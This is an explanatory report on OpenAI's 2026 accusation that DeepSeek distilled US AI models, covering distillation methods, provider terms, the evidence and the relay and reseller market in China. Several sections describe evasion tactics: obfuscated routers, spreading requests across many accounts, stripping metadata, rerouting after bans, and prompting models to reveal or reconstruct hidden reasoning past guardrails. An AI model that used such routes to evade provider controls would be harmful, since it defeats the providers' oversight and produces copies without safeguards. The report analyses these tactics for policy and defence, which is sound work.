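# OpenAI's account of how DeepSeek evaded its access limits, and how US AI companies defend against distillation

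## What distillation is and why US companies restrict it

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The model being trained is called the student, and the other, usually stronger, model is called the teacher. AI companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. A developer can also distill a competitor's model by buying access, sending it a large number of requests and training on the responses. This is called adversarial distillation when the teacher's owner has forbidden it, usually because the student would compete with the teacher.

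On February 12, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent a memo about distillation to the US House of Representatives committee on China. Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo wrote that day that OpenAI had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories. Google published a report on similar activity at the same time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on February 23.

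DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released the large language models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is V3 with further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens those that score well. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, which very few released models could do at the time, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025). The best known of those few was OpenAI's o1. OpenAI hid o1's step-by-step text from users, but DeepSeek showed R1's and let anyone download the model. Rumors that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models were already circulating when R1 appeared.

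### Learning from probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked at Google. The most accurate systems were very large networks, or averages of many networks, and they needed too much computing power to run for large numbers of users. The three researchers wanted to transfer what the big system had learned into a small one.

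Their method relies on the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers. A network that recognizes images gives a probability to every category it knows. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "BMW" nearly all the probability and "garbage truck" very little, but still many times more than "carrot". Those ratios contain much of what the network has learned about which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

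To make the slivers large enough to learn from, Hinton and colleagues softened the probabilities. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each category, then converts the scores:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to about 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are roughly 70%, 21% and 9%. The student trains on these "soft targets", at the same raised temperature, by minimizing

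$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

where $q_k$ is the teacher's probability for category $k$ and $p_k$ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1.

Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. In another version of the test, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

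### Learning from text alone

Someone who wants to distill GPT-5 or Claude from outside receives only the text of the model's answers. Customers reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The teacher's full probabilities and internal workings stay with its owner. Researchers call distillation from text alone black-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines white-box distillation as the kind that needs the teacher's internal states or its probability for each token (a word or piece of a word).

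The standard black-box method is older than the chatbots. Kim and Rush (2016) described it in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* as a way to shrink translation models. A translation model in effect gives a probability to every possible output sentence. Ideally, the student would match all these probabilities, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so nobody can compute a loss that sums over all of them. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the teacher's distribution with one sentence, the best translation they could find by searching the teacher's likely outputs. The loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives that sentence. In practice, one trains a teacher, saves its translations of a set of source sentences, and trains the student on them as if a person had written them.

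Students that learned from the teacher's whole sentences translated English to German better than students that learned from its word-by-word probabilities, and Thai to English about as well. This was so even though, in the German–English test, the teacher gave the chosen sentence an average probability of only 1.3%. These models were small by today's standards, but the result is a reason to doubt that a provider can stop distillation merely by withholding the probabilities.

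For a chatbot the distiller collects $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the teacher's answers $y_i$ and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Training adjusts the student to make the teacher's answers likely. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?", the teacher answers "102", and the student handles that answer as two tokens, "10" and "2". Before the adjustment, the student gives "10" a probability of 0.5, and gives "2" a probability of 0.4 when it follows "10". The whole answer then has a probability of 0.2, and the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. If an adjustment raises the two token probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, the answer's probability rises to 0.72 and the loss falls to 0.33. The student learns very little from one example, so the distiller needs many prompts, chosen to cover the skill it wants. This is why adversarial distillation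 tends to show up as a large volume of requests.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of pure imitation. The student sees only good answers, so it never learns which of its own habits to drop. It also trains by continuing the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. The proposed method has the untrained student answer the same prompts once, then trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small open models as students, this matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. It required nothing from the teacher beyond the answers already collected.

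### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

A distiller can collect more than a model's finished answers. Distillation today is often just a way to have one model write training data for another, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

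A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model produces while it works on a task. The loss for training on traces is the same as before, except that $y_i$ now contains the working as well as the result. The student can then copy every intermediate step in a page of correct algebra, rather than just the answer "102". Several research groups have trained students on such traces to improve their reasoning. Providers usually hide the traces or show only a summary, but a distiller can ask for a substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out. The resulting reconstruction may differ from the original trace, but it can still serve as training data.

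When a teacher model provides grades, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. For example, the student might make four attempts at a programming problem, which the teacher scores 2, 9, 4 and 8 out of ten. Reinforcement learning then makes the attempts that scored 9 and 8 more likely and the other two less likely. The teacher is acting as a reward model, the part of the training process that supplies the score. Anthropic also reported requests of this type. Because the student may never train on a sentence the teacher wrote, a search of its output for the teacher's phrasing could easily miss the connection. Written comments can replace numerical scores. *EvoOPD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned a black-box teacher's textual feedback into a training signal on the student's own attempts.

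Press accounts of the OpenAI memo used "distillation" in both senses. Seetharaman and Arámburo described it as grading, in which an older, more powerful model evaluates the quality of a newer model's answers. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reading of the same memo, described extracting results from US models to train the next version of R1. Most definitions, including Toner's and Nolan's, start from this second sense, in which the teacher's outputs are training material. The distinction affects how to interpret logs, because many requests to score answers and many requests to solve problems are both signs of distillation, but they indicate different stages of building a model.

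None of these methods copies the teacher itself. Toner told the senators that an attacker who wants to steal a model outright needs the file of its weights (the numbers that make it up), which is probably several terabytes for a leading model. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its own training, though how much this helps is disputed.

### What the providers allow and forbid

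Distillation is not improper in itself. Google distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper, and Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method. Academics also distill commercial models, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-5-Chat. Toner says the field largely accepts this as long as the researchers are not building a commercial rival.

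The providers make much the same distinction. Under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, which covers businesses and API users, customers own the output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, with two exceptions. They may train a model meant mainly to sort or classify data, provided they do not distribute or sell it, and they may use outputs to customize OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service. The agreement also bans "model extraction or stealing attacks", trading in API keys (the codes that identify a paying account), reselling access to an account and getting around rate limits. For individual users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) add a ban on extracting output automatically or by program.

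Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise give customers ownership of their outputs but bar them from using the service to train competing models, reselling it without approval, or helping anyone else do either. In late 2024, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* similarly banned developing competing models. Grades and written-out chains of reasoning are also outputs, so terms like these cover all the material a distiller might collect.

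What counts as competing is less clear. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits customers to train tools for summarizing, searching or judging the sentiment of text, and prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing. But it also prohibits using outputs as "training targets for models", which, read literally, would prohibit many of the permitted tools. Anthropic's commercial reason for the restriction is that a customer who trains a rival on Claude is using Anthropic's investment to compete with it. Its safety reason is that a model trained on Claude's outputs will not have Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how anyone uses it.

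These restrictions are contractual. Toner described adversarial distillation as a breach of the terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation", though she said that recreating a competitor's training data might in some cases amount to improperly acquiring trade secrets. Winston & Strawn's *Is AI Distillation by DeepSeek IP Theft?* argued that patent and trade-secret claims looked unpromising on the public facts and that contract was the better route. The provider's most immediate remedy is to close the account.

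### Who may use the service at all

A second rule restricts developers in China whether or not they compete with OpenAI. Customers may not use OpenAI's service, or offer it to others, outside the countries it supports. The list of supported countries for the API includes Taiwan but neither mainland China nor Hong Kong. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that the company began blocking API traffic from unsupported places more strictly in July 2024. OpenAI also blocks customers who use payment methods from those countries. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in September 2025 that some users in China still reach ChatGPT or Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from.

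Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China either, and it restricts access by ownership as well as location. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore meet the geographical condition in OpenAI's agreement, since Singapore is on OpenAI's list, and still be barred from using Claude.

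The rules on access and use are separate, and a provider needs different evidence to show that a customer broke each one. A student in Shanghai who asks ChatGPT to correct an essay breaks only the access rule, while a start-up in California that trains a rival chatbot on Claude's answers breaks only the use rule. If OpenAI's allegations are true, DeepSeek's employees broke both. A provider can often establish an access breach from its own records, because network addresses and payment details can indicate where a customer is. A use breach happens on someone else's computers, so the provider has to infer it from the pattern of requests or from the model that later appears.

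## What OpenAI's February 2026 memo says DeepSeek employees did

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of distillation for about a year when it sent the House committee its February 2026 memo. In 2025 it had given the same committee some details that do not appear in published accounts of the memo.

### The allegations of 2025

Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had taken data from OpenAI without permission. Just Security, a US journal of law and national security, reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that the two companies were banning accounts they suspected of distillation and trying to identify the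 people behind them, with DeepSeek among the suspects.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, sounded more certain on Fox News, where he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. OpenAI declined to give Nolan details of it, but a spokesperson said that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading US models. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

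In April 2025 the House committee concluded that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used "unlawful model distillation techniques". Leaders of US AI companies had met with the committee and said they were highly confident that this had happened. The committee said DeepSeek staff worked under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels. It called the techniques unlawful, but the rule it cited was OpenAI's terms of use. Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, quoted the finding to the committee a year later in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

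The committee also printed a passage from a letter in which OpenAI described its own review. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had bypassed guardrails in its models to extract their reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and rework training data. It also wrote that R1 showed reasoning structures and phrases that matched the behavior of OpenAI's models. OpenAI thought it likely that DeepSeek had also used open-source models to produce training data, but did not report this as a finding.

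Of these claims, outsiders could test only the resemblance, by comparing R1's text with OpenAI's. The quoted passage contains no examples or measurements. Similar phrasing alone would be weak evidence of distillation, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages can pick up its habits without anyone sending OpenAI a request. Mahmood told the committee that V3, the model R1 was built on, often identified itself as ChatGPT, and took this as a sign of how much DeepSeek had distilled. Web text could have caused that too. Similar reasoning would be harder to explain this way, because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and few of them can have reached the web. But two models trained by reinforcement learning on similar mathematics problems might develop similar habits independently.

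Mahmood also said that independent reporting had corroborated the committee's finding. The two articles cited for this are Nolan's, which reports Sacks's remark and OpenAI's refusal to elaborate, and a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI's own inquiry. These accounts all trace back to US AI companies, mostly OpenAI, so having several of them adds little to the case.

Estimates of the scale also differ. The committee described dozens of accounts, while Mahmood thought DeepSeek's researchers had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples. A few thousand requests would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary business customer's traffic.

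### Accounts, employees and routers

In its memo of February 12, 2026, "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", OpenAI discussed distillation as part of a wider argument about competition with China. It also told the committee that DeepSeek's chatbot had censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, and that Chinese models were "actively cutting corners" on safety. The exact wording of OpenAI's accusations matters because it competes with DeepSeek and wanted the government to act.

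Seetharaman and Arámburo quote OpenAI as writing that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing methods" to get around its access restrictions. These methods included "obfuscated third-party routers" and other ways of hiding where requests came from. A router forwards requests from many users, so OpenAI may see only the router, not the person who sent the request.

Here OpenAI names DeepSeek, and the word "observed" implies that it has records of the accounts' activity. If an account sends requests through a router on weekday afternoons, Hangzhou time, OpenAI still has to work out who controls it, establish that this person works for DeepSeek, and judge whether they were acting for the company. A DeepSeek engineer who used a router to get help with a hobby project would also break OpenAI's access rules, possibly without DeepSeek's knowledge.

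NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, is more cautious, reporting that an internal review at OpenAI "suggests" the accounts tried to get around the company's guardrails. Neither article explains how OpenAI identified the employees. Perhaps someone connected directly before moving behind a router, or paid for two accounts with the same card. Anthropic's own report, eleven days later, listed the kinds of evidence it had used: matching network addresses, request metadata (what a provider records about a request apart from its text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies.

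### Code that collected outputs

OpenAI was firmer about its next accusation, writing "We also know that DeepSeek employees developed code" to reach US models and obtain outputs for distillation "in programmatic ways". Such a program is easy to write. It reads a prompt from a file, sends it to the model, saves the answer, then repeats this for the next one. If each answer takes five seconds, 10,000 prompts take about 14 hours, or about 42 minutes with twenty requests running at once.

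API customers routinely write such code, so the accusation depends on the memo's claim that this code was "for distillation". That purpose might be clear from the code itself, for instance if it saved each answer in a format meant for training.

OpenAI's claim to "know" about the code is puzzling, because the code ran on someone else's computers and the claim covers US models in general. OpenAI's own logs would not include requests to Claude or Gemini. Another company may have shared what it had seen, or OpenAI may have seen the program itself. Programmers routinely paste code into ChatGPT to ask for help, and if a DeepSeek employee did so, the code would be in OpenAI's records. This is a guess, but it would explain why OpenAI wrote "know".

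Even if OpenAI's claim is entirely correct, it covers only the collection of outputs, not whether DeepSeek trained a model on them or which model. Bloomberg links the outputs to the next generation of R1 but quotes no sentence from OpenAI that makes this connection. DeepSeek had released only minor upgrades since R1, and according to Bloomberg it had hoped to release a new agentic model in late 2025. In February 2026, nobody outside DeepSeek could compare the next generation of R1 with OpenAI's models.

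### Resellers and unnamed developers

Other parts of the memo concern Chinese AI developers more generally. OpenAI described networks of "unauthorized resellers of OpenAI's services", which it said were another way of evading its controls. The words NDTV quotes do not identify the resellers' customers. However, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, describes OpenAI as claiming that DeepSeek itself relied on the resellers to develop more sophisticated methods of distillation. That accusation is much more specific. The existence of a reseller market is weak evidence about any one company, because a reseller can have many customers who only want a chatbot.

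The two accounts also differ on safety. FDD mentions potential efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons, which would be an attack on ChatGPT itself. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was concerned that safeguards often disappear when a developer copies a model's capabilities, which makes the copy easier to misuse in biology or chemistry. That loss is a defect in the copy and may be unintended.

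OpenAI said that distillation came largely from China and occasionally from Russia, and that it had persisted despite efforts to remove the users responsible. Mahmood quotes the memo as pointing to "several major Chinese LLM [large language model] providers" and some university laboratories. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) quotes it as saying that their use of OpenAI's models would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models through distillation. That phrase doesn't establish what the users did with the results. A university group that has ChatGPT solve 50,000 physics problems might be training a competing model or measuring how often ChatGPT gets physics wrong.

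In the same memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to the use of its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models". Frontier models are the most capable ones. The Next Web, a technology news site, attributes the phrase to OpenAI's terms of service, but The Deep View quotes it from the memo. OpenAI's business agreement has a broader ban that also covers competing models that are far less capable.

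### From reasoning traces to pipelines

OpenAI also told the committee that Chinese developers had moved from copying reasoning traces to what it called "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", which combine synthetic data, data cleaning and preference optimization. According to Mahmood, OpenAI reported that attackers were using its models to filter data and simulate human feedback, as well as to produce training examples.

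Synthetic data is training material written by a model. For example, a developer with 200 programming exercises that wants its model to program better can ask the teacher for 25 variations on each, with solutions, to get 5,000 examples. The teacher writes the questions as well as the answers, and the developer can request more of the kinds of exercise the student does badly on.

Cleaning removes bad examples, which matters because a student that learns by imitation also imitates mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 solutions are wrong. The developer uses the teacher to check them all, and it rejects 900 of the wrong ones but also 200 of the 4,000 correct ones. That leaves 3,900 examples, 100 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 2.6%. The developer can also use the teacher to clean material it didn't write, such as web pages or the student's own attempts, and the teacher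 then still influences what the student learns.

Preference optimization trains the student on comparisons. The student writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. AI companies have long paid people to make these choices, and simulating human feedback means having the teacher make them instead. One common method is direct preference optimization. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimizes

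$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives an answer, and $p_0$ is the same probability for a copy of the student saved before this stage began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the saved copy. At the start the student and the copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to about 1.39 and, with $\beta$ set at 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.41.

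None of these steps is unusual. Toner lists AI-generated text and AI-generated rankings among the things that go into training data for leading models. OpenAI objects to its own model being used to do this work for a competitor. Businesses also pay OpenAI to generate examples, clean up records and compare draft answers, which makes the activity harder to recognize from requests alone. OpenAI's case depends more on knowing who is behind the account as the pipeline becomes more varied.

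OpenAI had already told the committee in its 2025 letter that DeepSeek employees were using OpenAI's models to grade answers and to filter and transform data. Much of the pipeline was therefore in use by April 2025 at the latest. By 2026 more developers may have been using these methods, or they may have joined the steps into one automated system. OpenAI attributed the grading and filtering to DeepSeek in 2025, but in 2026 it described the pipelines as a development among Chinese companies. Mahmood counts DeepSeek among those companies.

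### What is missing

The reports by Reuters and Bloomberg do not give the number of accounts or requests involved in the activity described in the memo, or its dates. Mahmood and Toner, who both cite the memo in their testimony to Congress, do not give these details either. None of these sources quotes a prompt that DeepSeek employees sent, or any evidence that OpenAI's outputs ended up in a particular DeepSeek model.

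The number of requests would help show whether DeepSeek was experimenting or producing training data in bulk. Three thousand answers might teach a capable model a new format for its reasoning, while three million could cover many skills. Dates would show which models the outputs could have influenced, since anything DeepSeek collected after January 2025 came too late for the original R1. Outsiders could use sample prompts to judge whether the purpose was distillation.

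The US government later made some of the same claims. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI date DeepSeek's campaigns to 2024 or earlier and connect them with the training of V3 and R1.

OpenAI had a good reason not to disclose its methods, since describing how it spotted the accounts would help other users avoid detection. That reason applies less to totals. Anthropic published its totals that same month, about 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges for three Chinese companies combined, while only outlining its methods. Toner called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three US companies' reports. Toner concluded from all three that there is "strong evidence" of Chinese companies distilling American models, a conclusion OpenAI's memo could hardly support alone.

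### Responses to the memo

DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment. DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately answer Bloomberg's, and OpenAI declined to discuss the memo. In April, when the White House issued its own memo on distillation, The Next Web wrote that DeepSeek had not publicly responded. DeepSeek's silence is poor evidence of whether the claims are true, because even a company that had done nothing wrong would find it hard to rebut claims about accounts that nobody had identified.

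John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee, responded the day OpenAI sent the memo and treated its accusations as fact. He called the alleged conduct part of the Chinese Communist Party's playbook, "steal, copy, and kill", and said Chinese companies would keep exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". Reuters and Bloomberg reported accusations against DeepSeek and its employees, but neither article mentions evidence that the party directed them.

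## How resellers and relay services hide who is using a model

OpenAI told the House committee that accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees had used routers to hide where their requests came from. Many lawful businesses also use routers, and so do large numbers of people in China who only want a chatbot or a coding assistant. A provider therefore needs to know what kind of router a customer is using before it can judge that customer.

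### What the provider can record

When a customer connects directly, the provider can record the network address, account, payment method and time of each request. The account includes contact details and sometimes proof of identity. Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). These details are most useful in combination. For example, if an account registered in Canada with a Canadian card sends all its requests from Hangzhou during Hangzhou office hours, the provider has a reason to look closer.

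A relay replaces most of the information that identifies a customer with its own. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement. The customer sends an encrypted request to the relay instead of the provider. The relay decrypts the request, so the relay's operator can read it. The relay then forwards it to the provider over a second encrypted connection and passes the answer back. The customer pays the relay, and the relay pays for the model. The provider sees the relay's network address, account and payment card. It still receives the prompt, though the relay may have altered it.

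A relay also keeps the provider from seeing the pattern of one user's requests over time. If a developer collected training data by sending 20,000 requests a day from its own account, the volume alone would attract attention. But if the developer used a relay that spread those requests evenly across 500 accounts, along with 200,000 requests a day from other customers, each account would send 440 requests a day, and only 40 of them would come from the developer. The rest might be homework, translation and debugging.

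Some evidence remains if the developer built its 20,000 prompts from one template, because the prompts will resemble each other even when they come from different accounts. The accounts may also resemble each other. The US government's September 2026 advisory mentions accounts with similar registration and payment details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The provider can use such similarities to link all 500 accounts to one operator, but it needs help from someone else or a mistake by a customer to identify who the operator's customers are.

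Even a verified name may not identify the person using an account. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which some people register or buy accounts, others run the relays, others resell the access, and almost nobody does all three. Qian reports, partly from informal conversations, that agents recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks in person. The account would then carry the real name and face of someone who doesn't use it. Qian writes that suppliers can set up a new relay within hours of a provider closing an account.

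### Authorized and unauthorized intermediaries

Some intermediaries have the provider's permission. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud platform. Microsoft has a contract with each customer, so an accountable company knows who the customer is even if OpenAI doesn't.

Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single account. Qian writes that they charge standard rates under transparent agreements, and OpenRouter discloses where it sends requests.

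An unauthorized reseller sells access, such as a ChatGPT login or API credit, without the provider's approval. A transfer station is an unauthorized service that relays software requests to US models, usually through a server outside China. Its customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and don't need a foreign bank card or a virtual private network.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access using its own credentials, gets around the provider's regional limits and does not disclose how requests reach the model. The definition excludes Azure, OpenRouter and software that customers run privately with their own API key.

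Chinese sources often use "transfer station" more broadly, for any service between a user and a model company. *How to Identify a Reliable "AI Transfer Station"* (Yang, 2026) cites Ji Yan, a specialist at China Mobile's cloud business, who divided the market into three groups: large cloud platforms, companies that buy official API allowances in bulk and resell them, and gray-market services that split up pools of shared accounts or break into the web versions of foreign models. Ji considered the bulk resellers fairly low-risk. China Mobile runs one of the large platforms, so Ji was also recommending his employer's product. A bulk reseller could satisfy Chinese regulators and still break the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both forbid unapproved resale.

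A provider that refused all requests from intermediaries would lose many legitimate customers. Software developers use routers to manage their API keys, choose between models, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). A company that built its customer-service system on an aggregator would lose access to the model because of another customer's actions. Blocking only the busiest users could also shut out legitimate customers. Heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

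Even an authorized intermediary can have dishonest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list cloud providers and aggregators among the routes that Chinese AI companies used for distillation. A model provider that allows access through these intermediaries has to rely partly on their checks.

### The House committee's findings on relay tools

In April 2026, two months after receiving OpenAI's memo, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. Most of the report concerns chips and chipmaking equipment, but one of its eight findings deals with access to AI models. The committee identified open-source relay software as the core of the system for getting around US providers' restrictions. This software, which anyone can download, takes in requests, converts them to the format a particular model needs and sends them on. Programmers had copied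 and modified two public repositories of this software about 11,000 times.

That figure shows how easy the software is to obtain, but not how many transfer stations exist, because a programmer may copy a repository and never run it, or run it to manage a company's own keys. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified ran on open-source systems of this kind, which is better evidence that resellers depend on them.

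The committee also described three businesses built on these tools. The first had customers including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and two leading Chinese universities. It advertised "model distillation training" as a main use and aimed its service at people US platforms had repeatedly banned. Its price list included "ban cost" alongside bandwidth and currency exchange. The second claimed more than 20,000 customers and appeared to use accounts tied to US universities. The third was a wholesaler that supplied over 70 smaller relay operators and handled more than $1 million of API use a day.

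The advertisement for distillation is the most revealing of these details because it shows that at least one seller expected customers to want relayed access for training models. But the committee took its descriptions of the businesses largely from their own websites, where an operator has reason to exaggerate. A large company's name on a customer list also doesn't show which department bought access or how that department used it. The committee did not name DeepSeek as a customer. It also noted that it had not confirmed whether US providers knew of each service or had traced abuse to it.

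The committee found that the relay operators' traffic ran over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and concluded that every prompt and output was accessible to entities answerable to the Chinese state. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the encryption that Wu and colleagues describe. A telephone company that carries an encrypted request can see its destination but normally can't read it. The relay's operator can read it, and Chinese authorities might demand the operator's records, but both would be true whichever network carried the traffic.

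In June, China's Ministry of State Security (2026) warned users that some transfer stations send data abroad without the required security assessment and could leak state secrets. At least one operator has been detained, according to Tech Planet's *Reselling Tokens*, a Chinese report on the business. Both facts count against treating the whole market as a state operation, though they don't rule out official tolerance.

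### Shared subscriptions and several routes

In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies used transfer stations to get around regional limits and make their requests harder to trace. They say the companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

Sharing a subscription saves money because its price is flat, while API customers pay for each token. If a $200 monthly subscription allows use that would cost $1,000 through the API, a developer who needs only a fifth of that allowance pays $200 either way. Five such developers sharing the subscription pay $40 each. They look to the provider like one unusually busy person. SecureWorld reports that the agencies singled out the Chinese developer StepFun for pooling employees' accounts and balancing work across those accounts.

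According to the agencies, the companies also spread their requests over several providers and routes, and switched automatically when a provider blocked one. Suppose a developer divides 300,000 requests equally between a cloud platform, an aggregator and a transfer station. If the provider blocks the transfer station after 50,000 requests, the developer's system sends the station's remaining 50,000 through the other two. The provider might think that one customer had stopped using the model and two others had started using it more.

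Much of this is normal engineering. A bank might also use a central system to choose the cheapest route for each request and to switch when a service fails. SecureWorld also lists automatically stripping identifying metadata from requests among the tactics in the advisory, and a bank would have less reason to do that. Privacy could explain some of it, but stripping metadata and then resuming through another route after a ban is harder to explain innocently.

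### What buyers receive

Nobody has a reliable count of transfer stations, but academic audits give some idea of the market and its quality. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA security research center in Germany, searched papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called commercial language models and had public code. Of these, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then looked for the same web addresses in other public code and eventually identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

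The researchers then tested eight models on each of three services. They sent prompts chosen to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. On two of the three services, the answers from the model sold as GPT-5 were most like those of a small open Chinese model. When the researchers tried this method on services whose true models they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. That rate would produce about one false alarm in 24 checks, so error is unlikely to explain most of the mismatches. The researchers caution that a match doesn't prove which model was running.

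Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions through the official API, but only about 37% through each of the three services.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar audit of 20 relays with newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers from seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official ones, as did answers from two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Five relays also reported thousands more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers chose services with English interfaces and tested them from the United States, so their results may not apply to transfer stations in China.

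If a dishonest relay swaps in another model, a developer that pays for 100,000 answers from GPT-5 may train its student model on answers from a model weaker than the student. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies ran sophisticated checks on answer quality to detect providers' countermeasures. The same checks could help them catch a reseller that swapped models.

### Why ordinary users in China buy relayed access

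People in China use relays because OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell to them directly, and because relays take local payment, offer many models in one place and are cheap. Qian found a typical price of one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of about 86% at roughly seven yuan to the dollar. Operators can charge so little because they collect free trial credits, divide up subscriptions, exploit educational and corporate discounts and, in some cases, use stolen credit cards. They also cut costs by substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer requested.

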